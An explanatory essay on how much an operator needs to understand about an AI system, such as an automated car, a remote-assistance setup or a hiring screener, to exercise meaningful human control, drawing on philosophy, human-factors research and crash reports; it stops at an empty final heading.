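# How Much an Operator Must Understand About an AI System to Control It

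## Why control requires understanding

The driver of an automated car can usually override it by braking or turning the wheel, but this helps little if the driver does not know what the car fails to detect. In 2016, a driver died in a car in autonomous mode after its software mistook a large white truck ahead for part of the sky. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions the crash as one reason to ask what sort of control people need over machines that act largely on their own. Whatever that driver knew, someone who assumes that the car detects trucks has no reason to brake for one until it is very close, when braking may not help.

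An operator is a person who supervises, directs or can override an AI system while it is in use, such as a driver, a doctor reading a program's diagnosis, an officer in charge of a weapon, or an employee who has a software agent work on company files. Each has some picture of the system's capabilities, meaning what it can and cannot do, how reliably, and under which conditions. The conditions are easy to leave out. "It brakes for vehicles ahead" might be true of a car on most days and still mislead its driver if the car often misses stationary vehicles.

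### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is enough control for people to steer a system according to their reasons and fairly be held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the British government's promise of "human control" over weapons was too weak, since somebody always sets a few parameters of a weapon's mission. It called for meaningful control over each individual attack, with adequate information for the operator and the planners, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

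Understanding was part of the idea from the start. Article 36 wanted operators to know, among other things, why a system had suggested a particular object as a target. The group also noted that the case for the lawfulness of anti-missile systems already in service on ships rested on the operator both understanding how the sensors work and controlling where and for how long the systems run.

People agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" much more than on what it means. Article 36 (2016) noted that different actors used it in different ways, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found that it still had no universally accepted definition and did not appear in international humanitarian law. There is less dispute that having a human present is not enough for control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two reasons. A person may have so little information, or so few options,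 that they only press a button when a light goes on. Or the person may significantly affect the outcome without being in a position to understand what the system can do.

### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

Their own account starts from a theory of human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked what makes people morally responsible for what they do, even when their actions have causes. Fischer and Ravizza's answer, guidance control, has two conditions. First, the mechanism that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and act on it. An agoraphobic person who cannot go out to help someone in the street fails this condition, because the phobia stops them from acting on a reason they fully accept. Second, the mechanism must be the agent's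 own, in the sense that the agent has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and cannot blame the coin afterwards.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that when a person acts through an autonomous system, the sensors, software and interface are as much a part of the mechanism that produces the action as the person's brain is. They therefore recast responsiveness to reasons as a "tracking" condition on the system's behaviour, and ownership of the mechanism as a "tracing" condition on the people around the system.

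Tracking requires that the system demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies failed this test. It gave good results on familiar pictures without tracking the animals at all, because it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

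The relevant reasons may come from someone other than the operator. An automated car should follow the traffic rules that a public authority has set, even if the person in the driver's seat would prefer otherwise. Tracking also does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses an unlawful weapon and it carries out exactly the unlawful attack the commander intended, the commander has control over it and is culpable because of that control.

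Tracing is where understanding becomes an explicit requirement. There must be at least one person, somewhere in the system's design history or its context of use, of whom both of these are true:

- (a) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system is capable of and what effects its use may have in the world;
- (b) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects, given the role they occupy.

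The term "tracing" refers to a familiar way of assigning blame. A drunk driver may be unable to act responsibly at the moment of the accident, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. Tracing works the same way for an autonomous system, except that the earlier decision may belong to someone else, such as an engineer or the officer who chose to deploy the system.

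The condition is demanding mainly because one person has to meet both requirements. A weapon's programmers might know its limits well but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders might accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody would then have both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon would be outside meaningful human control.

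Closing that gap from the commander's side would take a good deal of knowledge. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and the possible presence of civilians;
- its ability to comply with humanitarian law in that particular place;
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision;
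- whether the staff could deactivate it immediately;
- whether an enemy could tamper with its software or take it over;
- what training its human monitors have had.

They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure tells them to. Nearly everything on this long list concerns what the weapon will do and how to stop it. Only the question about tampering touches on the program's inner workings, and even there the general needs to know how vulnerable the weapon is more than how the code works.

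Tracing has an obvious limitation as a theory of what operators must know, because the person who understands the system need not be the operator. An engineer who knows that a car fails to distinguish white trucks from the sky, and who accepts responsibility for selling it, could satisfy the condition even if the driver knows nothing about the flaw. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go further in their advice to designers. They want everyone along the chain to be technically and psychologically capable of their own task, and they want evidence that drivers can in practice do what the design expects of them. But the tracing condition itself does not determine what a driver must know to do the task.

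### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The person must have causal power, a real ability to affect the system or its consequences. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but a broken one is only a "pseudo-option". An option that is merely unattractive still counts as real, which seems too lenient in some cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The paper treats this as a weakening of control.

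Epistemic access, the condition that concerns understanding, means that the person knows enough about their decision situation. Self-control means that they can choose and carry out any action open to them. Sleep deprivation can destroy self-control, and so can a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind is bound to wander. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions. Someone who oversees a university admissions system and uses the position to mark down applicants of colour lacks these, even if they have ample power, knowledge and self-control.

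Knowledge is thus one of several requirements for control, and real accidents seldom result from a lack of knowledge alone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal collisions of 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, both involved Ford cars in a mode that steers and controls speed but leaves the driver to watch for hazards, and both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Neither driver tried to brake, as the journalist David Shepardson reported, and three people died. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB blamed alcohol impairment together with distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. A better understanding of what the car could do might have discouraged the overreliance, but it could not have made up for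 the alcohol.

Knowledge in this sense does not require slow deliberation. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who realises that a robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision. The overseer looks much like the person who presses a button whenever a light goes on, but understands what is about to happen and what pressing the button will do.

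According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer should know what the system is doing and what state it is in, what risks and benefits are possible, what means of intervention exist, what each intervention would bring about, and which of those results is most desirable. They add that an overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation and still have enough epistemic access, as long as they know enough to achieve the relevant objectives of their oversight.

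Under this standard, whether a person understands the system depends on what they are there to do. Someone whose job is to catch unfair rankings in that admissions system needs to recognise an unfair ranking and know that the committee will act on a correction. They may be able to do the whole job without knowing what kind of model produced the ranking. Someone who had to repair the model would need to know a lot more about it, and someone who only had to switch it off during a power failure would need to know much less.

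The standard risks being circular if "enough" just means "whatever turns out to be enough", because it can then be applied only after an accident and gives no guidance beforehand. It becomes useful once someone names a particular risk and an action that would avert it, because one can then ask what a person would have to know to take that action. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of "sufficient" as essential, since different settings call for different levels of knowledge and power. They call how much effectiveness is enough for a given setting an open and important question, and they leave it aside.

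### Ability, authority and responsibility

If a driver lacks the knowledge to use an override, should the driver answer for the crash? Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility takes causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, so a driver without the relevant knowledge is not fully responsible. Engineers reached a similar conclusion by another route. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, proposed an ordering for any person or machine with a share in control:

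ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and they should be held responsible only for tasks they have authority over.

Ability here means more than skill with the controls. As *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) applies the concept to AI, it covers perceiving the state of the system and its surroundings, analysing that information, deciding and acting. It also includes resources such as time, so a car that waits until the last second to warn its driver has reduced the driver's ability, however skilled the driver is. The paper's example of a violated ordering is a driver who has final authority over a fully autonomous car but has lost track of the situation, or whose driving skills have decayed from disuse. Another is a manager who has the last word on whom to hire but merely signs off the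 software's recommendations.

A driver who does not know what an automated car fails to detect has full authority to override it and may bear full legal responsibility for it, but lacks the ability to control it fully. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person takes the blame for something they had no ability to control.

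Taken literally, the ordering would also require designers to remove the override from anyone unable to use it well, which few would want. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated vehicles, the designers let the car take over in emergencies too fast for human reactions, but they knowingly left the driver the power to take control back because the legal rules of the time required it. An override that a driver can rarely use well may still occasionally save a life. A mismatch between ability and responsibility seems worse. Giving the operator more ability, which often means more understanding, or holding the operator responsible for less would remedy it.

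### When the driver has to act

In automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. Outside that domain, a human driver is responsible. A driver who does not know the domain's limits therefore does not know when they become responsible.

The other common reference is the scale of driving automation, from level 0 to level 5, published by the engineering standards body SAE International. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise it, at levels 0 to 2 the human is still driving, even if the car steers and brakes, and must supervise constantly and intervene as needed. At levels 3 to 5 the human is not driving, but at level 3 they must resume driving when the car requests it. The person in the driver's seat needs special skill in dealing with the automation unless the car operates above level 3.

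Drivers need to know different things at different levels of automation. At level 2, only the driver is there to notice what the car has missed, so the driver has to know what it typically misses. At level 3, the car is supposed to detect its own limits and signal for help, so the driver most needs to know what that signal looks like and how soon to respond. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that a comparison of driver skills with task demands showed a critical gap around level 3.

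They also report on a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that no one is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in the cars they buy. The examiners did not think more lessons would solve the problem. They considered training people to monitor automation unviable, because it would take extensive instruction and personal characteristics that not everybody has. This is a small sample from one country, but the objection is serious for any account in which the operator simply has to learn more.

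### How much understanding is enough

All these accounts make understanding a condition of control, but none specifies how much is needed. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether the tracing condition requires expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only knowledge of how the system typically behaves. Kozlovski explains that the theory of meaningful human control is intentionally vague on this point so that people can adapt it to different designs. Santoni de Sio and colleagues hold that controllers have more meaningful control the more practical skill and theoretical knowledge they possess, but place the degree required for moral responsibility outside the theory's scope. This graded view is in tension with the standard of Sterz and colleagues, under which knowledge beyond what the objective requires does not make an operator's understanding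 any more sufficient.

Writers who take a position disagree. Liu and Xu hold that humans must understand how an AI system makes decisions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which deals with systems that need safety certification, takes nearly the opposite view of operators who have to take over from a machine. It says they must understand the reason for the takeover but do not need to know the model's internal logic. Knowing the rationale of the fail-safe strategy is more useful to them, since from it they can learn the purpose of the transfer and what they must do next.

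The driver of an automated car may need to know when the object detector misidentifies things and how quickly to retake control, but usually does not need to know what the raw sensor signals look like or how much data the developers used to train the detector. A driver who knows that the car tends to miss stationary vehicles can watch for them, and one who knows that a takeover request leaves only a few seconds will stay in the driver's seat. Learning that the training set held ten million images instead of five million would probably not change what the driver does.

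The contrast is plausible as a rough guide for drivers, but it may not hold for other operators. The items on the "need to know" side may also be less manageable than they sound. An object detector can fail in so many ways, depending on the light, weather, angle and object, that no driver could learn them all.

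## Working out what a particular operator has to know

A driver needs to know about only some of an object detector's many possible failures, and only some other facts about the car. One way to choose these is to start from what the driver might do. A decision-relevant fact is one that changes what an operator should do while the operator can still do it. An operator's required understanding is the set of decision-relevant facts for their role and the system's design.

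Working out what an operator has to know takes four steps. The analyst names what the operator controls, lists the decisions this leaves to them, lists the facts that could change each decision, and removes the facts that the operator cannot use or does not need. Analysts who begin with the facts, because the engineers already have them, usually produce a technical manual instead.

### What the operator controls and decides

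People can control an AI system in different ways. They may control its inputs, such as which scans go into a diagnostic program, or its outputs, which they can accept, correct or ignore. They may also control settings, such as a speed limit or a passing score. Some people control the data the system learns from, and others control deployment, meaning whether, where and for how long anyone uses the system. The driver of an automated car controls deployment when they switch the automation on. They also control a few settings and, through the brake and the wheel, the output, but they don't control the training data.

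People with the same job title can control different things. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes some remote operators of automated vehicles who send steering and speed commands, and others who send a path to follow or only a high-level instruction. An operator who steers remotely has to know the angle of the front wheels from moment to moment, but this information is less useful to one who approves a detour.

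The list of decisions should include those made before anything goes wrong. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) distinguishes prior control, in which people make the moral decisions before a problem occurs, from real-time control, in which they make them during the problem or shortly before it. For a driver, prior control includes choosing the route and deciding whether to use the automation on it, while real-time control includes braking. Leaving the system alone is also a decision, but it is easy to forget because the operator does nothing visible.

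Designers can work out much of what an operator has to know through goal-directed task analysis, which Endsley describes in *Determining SA Requirements*. "SA" stands for situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. The analysis identifies an operator's goals, the decisions they must make to achieve them, and the information they need to decide well. Analysts interview experienced operators, arrange their goals in a hierarchy and write the decisions under each goal as questions. They also keep asking why the operator wants a piece of information, because a pilot who reports needing the altitude may actually need to know how far the aircraft is from the ground, or from the altitude air traffic control assigned.

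The method has two features that matter for AI systems. It covers what operators would ideally like to know, even if no existing instrument could provide it, so its lists tend to be long. It also depends on interviewing people who know the job, and for a new kind of AI system there may be hardly any.

### Four questions for each fact

A long list needs pruning. A fact belongs in the required understanding only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

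1. Would knowing the fact change the best action?
2. Can the operator take that action?
3. Is there time to take it?
4. Does the design leave the matter to the operator, instead of already acting on the fact?

These questions combine several sources and are not an established test. They draw mainly on the oversight conditions of Sterz and colleagues, under which an overseer must know which action would avert a risk and have the power to take it. Sterz and colleagues don't treat time as a separate condition, but they note that an overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not know enough, and that an override available for a split second may give no real power. The question about design comes from engineering practice. The questions leave out two of the conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, because learning more about a system rarely supplies either.

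A made-up example shows how the question about the best action works. A driver is approaching roadworks and can leave the automation on or switch it off. Leaving it on saves effort worth 1 unit, and a crash would cost 1,000 units. If p is the extra chance of a crash with the automation on, the driver should leave it on only if

1,000 × p < 1, or p < 1 in 1,000.

A driver who believed that p was 1 in 10,000 and learns that it is 1 in 100 should switch the automation off. Learning instead that p is 1 in 5,000 would not change the decision. The driver therefore only needs to know whether p is above or below 1 in 1,000.

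Whether an operator has time to use a fact should be considered separately for each decision. A driver one second from hitting a stationary vehicle can't use the fact that the car tends not to detect them, but ten minutes earlier it could help the driver decide how closely to watch the road. A fact should be removed from the list only if the operator can't use it for any decision, including those made before the trip.

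If an operator has no way to act on a fact, the fault may lie in the role. An overseer who can see that a robot is about to injure someone, but has no stop button, should be given one rather than have that fact dropped from the list of what they need to know. Lack of power may also affect how much people feel they know. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

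Someone else may need to know a fact that the operator does not. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, places the user among many people who can influence a system, including designers, trainers, remote supervisors and regulators. The manufacturer, for example, can move a badly placed sensor that the driver can do nothing about. If nobody is expected to know about a serious flaw, the tracing condition fails, because no one both understands the flaw and answers for it.

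It is easy to overestimate how much a system's design reduces what its operator has to know. A driver whose car slows down automatically in fog may not need to know how fog affects its cameras, but if the car sometimes fails to recognise fog, the driver still has to know that it may not slow down. Automating a response often replaces one fact the operator has to know with another, which may be harder to learn because the failure is rarer.

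### Dividing the work between person and machine

Goal-directed task analysis starts from the operator's goals and deliberately sets the current technology aside. It therefore cannot determine what the machine should handle. Johnson et al., in *Coactive Design*, take up that problem for robots that work with people. They treat the person and the robot as interdependent, with each relying on the other for things it cannot do alone, or cannot do as well. Working together in this way makes three demands on the design:

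- Observability: each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each partner acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- Directability: each partner can influence what the other does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

The designer asks what information the partners need to share, who needs to share it with whom, and when it is relevant. Johnson et al. warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. They aim for enough of each property to support the chosen way of working together.

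To work out how much an operator needs to know, the designer breaks the task into parts and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each part requires. The designer then rates how well the person and the machine could each do the part, and how much each could help the other. For example, a robot built by the roboticist Terrence Fong could avoid obstacles but was not fully reliable at judging whether it could get past one. A person could help with that judgment, but only if the person could see the obstacle, the robot asked before going on, and the answer changed what the robot did. Fong used a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

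In this design, the person doesn't need to understand much. They must be able to judge the picture, and they must know that "yes" sends the robot forward and that silence leaves the decision to the robot. They don't have to know how the robot detects obstacles or watch for moments when it is unsure, because the robot asks. However, this works only if the robot is unsure when it is wrong, because it won't ask about an obstacle it confidently misjudges.

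Johnson et al. also used the method in a simulated disaster-response contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Each team operated a humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The delay meant that an operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance, so Johnson's team worked on making the walking software reliable. A person could easily recognise a hose, so they left that to the operator. The team won with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging, but we cannot tell from one contest how much of the win was due to the method and how much to the team's general engineering skill.

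Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend co-active design for a similar purpose. They list four properties of a system under meaningful human control. The second is that the people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system, its context and each other's abilities and limits. A person's representation is a mental model, the picture of a system that they use to predict it and choose actions. Incompatible representations can be dangerous. For example, nobody is driving if the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

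The property does not specify how detailed a representation should be, so designers have to set the level for each context. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give an example from the machine's side. A car that meets a pedestrian may need to represent only the pedestrian's position and path, or also their height, age and intentions. Designers face the same choice about the driver's picture of the car. A driver who knows only that the car follows the lane but can miss a parked lorry has a cruder picture than the software's own representation of the road, yet the two may be compatible enough for the driver to brake in time.

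### One car in three designs

Take one automated car with the same detector in three designs. In one, a driver must supervise constantly. In another, the driver may attend to other things but must take over when the car asks. In the last there is no driver, and a remote assistant helps when the car gets stuck. The assistant does not steer but marks points on the road for the car to follow. The same eight facts fare differently in each role:

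| Fact | Constant supervision | Takeover on request | Remote assistant, no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector tends to miss or misidentify | Needed: only the driver is there to notice | Mostly drops out, if the car reliably notices its own limits and asks | Needed for the scene in question: the assistant may have to correct the car's reading of it |
| The conditions the car can handle | Needed: the driver decides where to use the automation | Needed for planning the trip; during it, the car should signal when it reaches a limit | Drops out, unless the assistant can send the car outside those conditions |
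| Who is in control now | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The time budget | Needed: the hazard sets it, and there may be no warning | Needed: it limits what else the driver can do meanwhile | Mostly drops out while the car waits somewhere safe |
| What the car does if nobody responds | Needed: the driver must not count on a rescue | Needed: a car that stops in its lane calls for a quicker response than one that pulls over | Needed: it tells the assistant whether the car can safely wait |
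| Delay and quality of the video link | Does not arise | Does not arise | Needed: the assistant sees the scene late and only in part |
| Raw sensor signals | Drop out: the driver can see the road and has no time to interpret signals | Drop out for the same reason | Unclear: they may show what the camera picture does not |
| Volume of training data | Drops out: it changes no action | Drops out: it changes no action | Drops out: it changes no action |

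No operator role requires knowing how much data the system was trained on, but knowing what the data contained is sometimes useful.

The detector's mistakes are a harder case. With takeover on request, the driver can do without knowing about them only because the design is supposed to act on them. That relies heavily on the car's ability to detect its own limits, and also on the driver's ability to return to the task. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) calls it unrealistic to expect a driver in this role to stay alert and quickly regain awareness of the situation. If that is right, the driver may fail even if they know every fact in the table.

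Only the question of who is in control stays on the list unchanged. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* also discusses mode confusion, in which drivers are unsure whether the car is in manual or automated mode, or which automated mode it is in. Such a driver may know each mode well and still do the wrong thing.

Real cars do not always fit one column. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, and its maker advertises this. But the driver must supervise it at all times and take over when it signals. This driver needs the facts for both roles, although the advertising and long stretches of uneventful driving suggest that they need neither set.

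Unlike the drivers, the remote assistant cannot perceive a traffic situation directly or without delay, or react to it immediately, as *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) points out. The paper cites earlier work in which people who watched through video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. The assistant therefore also has to understand the technology between them and the road.

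*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) provides some evidence about which facts remote operators want. Nine experts, five considering remote driving and four considering remote assistance, rated 57 items of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary) for each phase of an intervention. For remote assistance, oil level and oil temperature scored 0 in every phase, while information about who has control scored between 1.5 and 2 and the vehicle's speed scored at least 1.75.

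The ratings for raw signals fit the common contrast less well. An additional sensor feed, such as one from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scored only 0.5 while the car drove itself but 1.5 while the assistant was helping it. Wolf and Diermeyer still left the feed out of their display, partly because the display already outlined detected objects in red. That is a reasonable use of the question about design, but the display can outline only objects that the car has detected. If the car has missed something, the raw feed might be the assistant's best chance of finding it.

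For remote driving, the score for an explanation of the AI's behaviour also depended on timing, at 1.4 during the handover to the human and 0.6 once the human was driving. This makes sense because knowing why the car handed over control helps the operator decide what to do next but is of little use after that. All of these figures are the opinions of four or five people about what a screen should permanently show, not what operators should learn in training or receive as a warning.

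Wolf and Diermeyer then had 36 people guide a simulated car using each of two displays, one of which hid some items while the car drove itself. People took 65 seconds on average with the reduced display and 77 with the full one, and they rated the reduced display as more usable. But everyone used the full display first and then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one, so practice could explain much of the gain in speed.

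### Hiring without a clock

An employer who uses AI to screen job applicants is under almost no time pressure. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, applicants answer set questions on video, and a program scores traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice. The employer sets the passing score and decides whom to hire, but gets no explanation of the scores. With days to think, the employer can use facts that a driver could not. The program learned from interviews with current employees and their performance ratings, so an employer who wants a more diverse workforce has reason to check whether it favours people who resemble the existing staff. The program's mistakes are harder to identify than those of a car's detector, which is clearly wrong if it misses a pedestrian. People disagree about what creativity or teamwork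 is, and the meaning changes from job to job, so the employer has to decide what competence means for this vacancy before anyone can say which scores are wrong.

Extra time does not guarantee better judgement either. Sterz and colleagues note that seeing a system's output first can bias a person's own assessment towards it. They also note that a manager who must both prevent unfairness and pick the best candidates may have conflicting aims. The employer might do better to assess some applicants before looking at their scores.

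### What the analysis cannot settle

One could object that all this avoids the real difficulty, which is that the "sufficient" understanding an operator needs is set by a moral threshold. A list of goals, decisions and facts cannot show how much risk it is acceptable to leave to an operator, or how often the operator may fail.

The objection is largely right, as the roadworks example shows. Tests of the car could establish the chance of a crash, but the threshold of 1 in 1,000 came from assuming that a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the effort of driving. The driver also enjoys the convenience while the road workers bear much of the risk, so it is not obvious that the driver's own valuation should count. Identifying the "best action" therefore involves moral judgement, even before anyone asks whether the operator knows enough.

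How much an operator has to know also depends on the purpose of the oversight. *Don't blame me* suggests that limited knowledge may matter less when people oversee a system mainly to improve its performance than when they oversee it to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise hold that checking whether a system stays within moral bounds requires deliberation in context and is "not a binary check".

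Much of what an operator must know can be worked out without moral judgment. A driver who does not recognise the takeover signal cannot respond to it, whatever level of risk society accepts. The analysis can identify such minimum requirements, the facts that are useless to a given operator, and the people who should have those facts instead. It can also show that nobody could fill a role because there are too many facts to learn or they arrive too late to use. With data on how operators perform, it can help estimate how many dangerous errors they would still fail to stop.

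It is up to the people who deploy and regulate the system to decide whether that remaining number is acceptable, though Calvert gives society at large a fundamental part in the decision. If deployers and regulators do not decide openly, by stating which failures an operator must catch and how reliably, whoever writes the training manual will decide for them.

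## Knowing where the system makes mistakes

A driver who supervises an automated car has to know what its object detector tends to miss. It helps to know the detector's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Knowing only that the detector sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help the driver decide when to watch more closely, because every detector does.

### How an object detector goes wrong

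An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and gives each box a label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. It can miss an object (a false negative), report one that isn't there (a false positive), or give an object the wrong label. For example, in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, a test car's software kept reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle. These errors affect the driver differently. A car that misses a pedestrian may not brake at all, while a false positive can make it brake hard for a shadow. If the car labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, it may brake too late because it predicts too low a speed.

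The software usually discards any box whose confidence score is below a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and a lower one does the opposite. Engineers describe the trade with two measures:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all objects actually present

In a hypothetical example, a set of images contains 100 pedestrians. With a high threshold, the detector reports 85 pedestrians, 80 of them real, so its precision is 94% and its recall is 80%. With a lower threshold, it reports 155, of which 95 are real. Recall rises to 95%, but precision falls to 61%. Even a very low threshold cannot recover a pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box.

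The developer normally sets the threshold, so a driver doesn't need to know its value but does need to know its effect. If the developer set it high to avoid needless braking, the driver has to watch for things the car doesn't brake for. If the developer set it low, the driver should be ready for sudden braking and should not conclude from a few false alarms that every alarm is false.

Precision and recall are averages, so they don't show where a detector's errors tend to cluster. Darkness and glare reduce what a camera can record, and a detector may do badly on an overturned lorry because few of its training images showed one. Errors can also cluster where people don't expect them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used a detector that judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. They told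 participants that it was right 78% of the time on average, but only 75% of the time in daytime or overcast weather, so it was probably not weakest in the dark.

The detector's accuracy also varied with the number of lights. It missed the lights in 10% of images with more than five and 38% of images with one to four, and it raised a false alarm in 14% of images with none.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

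Suppose a detector processes 1,000 images, each with one pedestrian in it, and that it performs as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Missed pedestrians | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 20% | 4.8% |

The overall figure, 95.2% of pedestrians found, does not describe the detector's performance well for either day or night. An operator who knows only this figure and has time to recheck 200 images can do no better than pick them at random, and will find about 10 of the 48 misses (48 × 200 ÷ 1,000 = 9.6). An operator who knows that the detector is weak at night will recheck the 200 night images and find all 40 misses among them.

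This assumes that the operator's recheck is perfect, which is optimistic for dark images. But even an operator who noticed only a quarter of the pedestrians the system missed at night would find 10, as many as a perfect recheck of a random sample would find.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether such a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall within the pattern, which for the night images is 40 ÷ 48, or 83%. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones, here 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. In their analysis of language models, they treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. The night images would not meet that cut-off, but they add that the right cut-off depends on the stakes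 and that a lower ratio may deserve attention in medical diagnosis, for example. A lower cut-off seems clearly justified for missed pedestrians too.

### Which patterns people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what makes an error boundary easy to learn. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers could not judge the objects on their own, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. If they accepted Marvin's answer, they gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, for no gain or loss. Marvin's mistakes followed a hidden rule, such as failing on every small circle.

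Workers scored higher when one rule covered all the errors than when it took two, such as "red squares" and "small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. But when the number of visible features was fixed, workers scored higher if a single rule mentioned more of them, because the errors were more specific.

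Workers also did better when Marvin's failures followed the rule more consistently. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects the rule covered, and on no others, workers found it harder to know when to trust Marvin but still improved with practice. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects the rule covered and 15% of the rest, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

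The payoffs help explain why. With consistent errors, accepting an answer outside the rule always earned 4 cents. With errors on both sides, it earned on average

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent.

Even a worker who knew the rule perfectly would have gained much less from it and would sometimes have lost 16 cents by following it.

These results may be too favourable. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not making an effort. This probably also removed some who tried to learn the rule and failed. The workers also found out after every choice whether it was right. A driver gets much less feedback, because a car can fail to detect a pedestrian on the pavement without anything happening.

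An operator who knows where a system fails can sometimes keep it out of those situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers planted failures in an AI. In one version, the AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could position their own units to draw the enemy out of that quarter, then keep using the AI. Similarly, a driver whose car performs poorly in the dark can choose a well-lit route.

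A system's stated confidence can also help people spot errors, if they learn to read it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to predict from an AI's confidence score whether its answer was right, and told them the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. But when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, their accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of them failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

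Li and Steyvers's results support the finding that people can learn regular errors from experience, but many people did not learn the reversed pattern, even though it was as simple and regular as the others. This was probably because they expected confidence to mean accuracy. Operators may need an explicit warning about an error pattern that contradicts their expectations, even if it is easy to state.

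### When an update moves the errors

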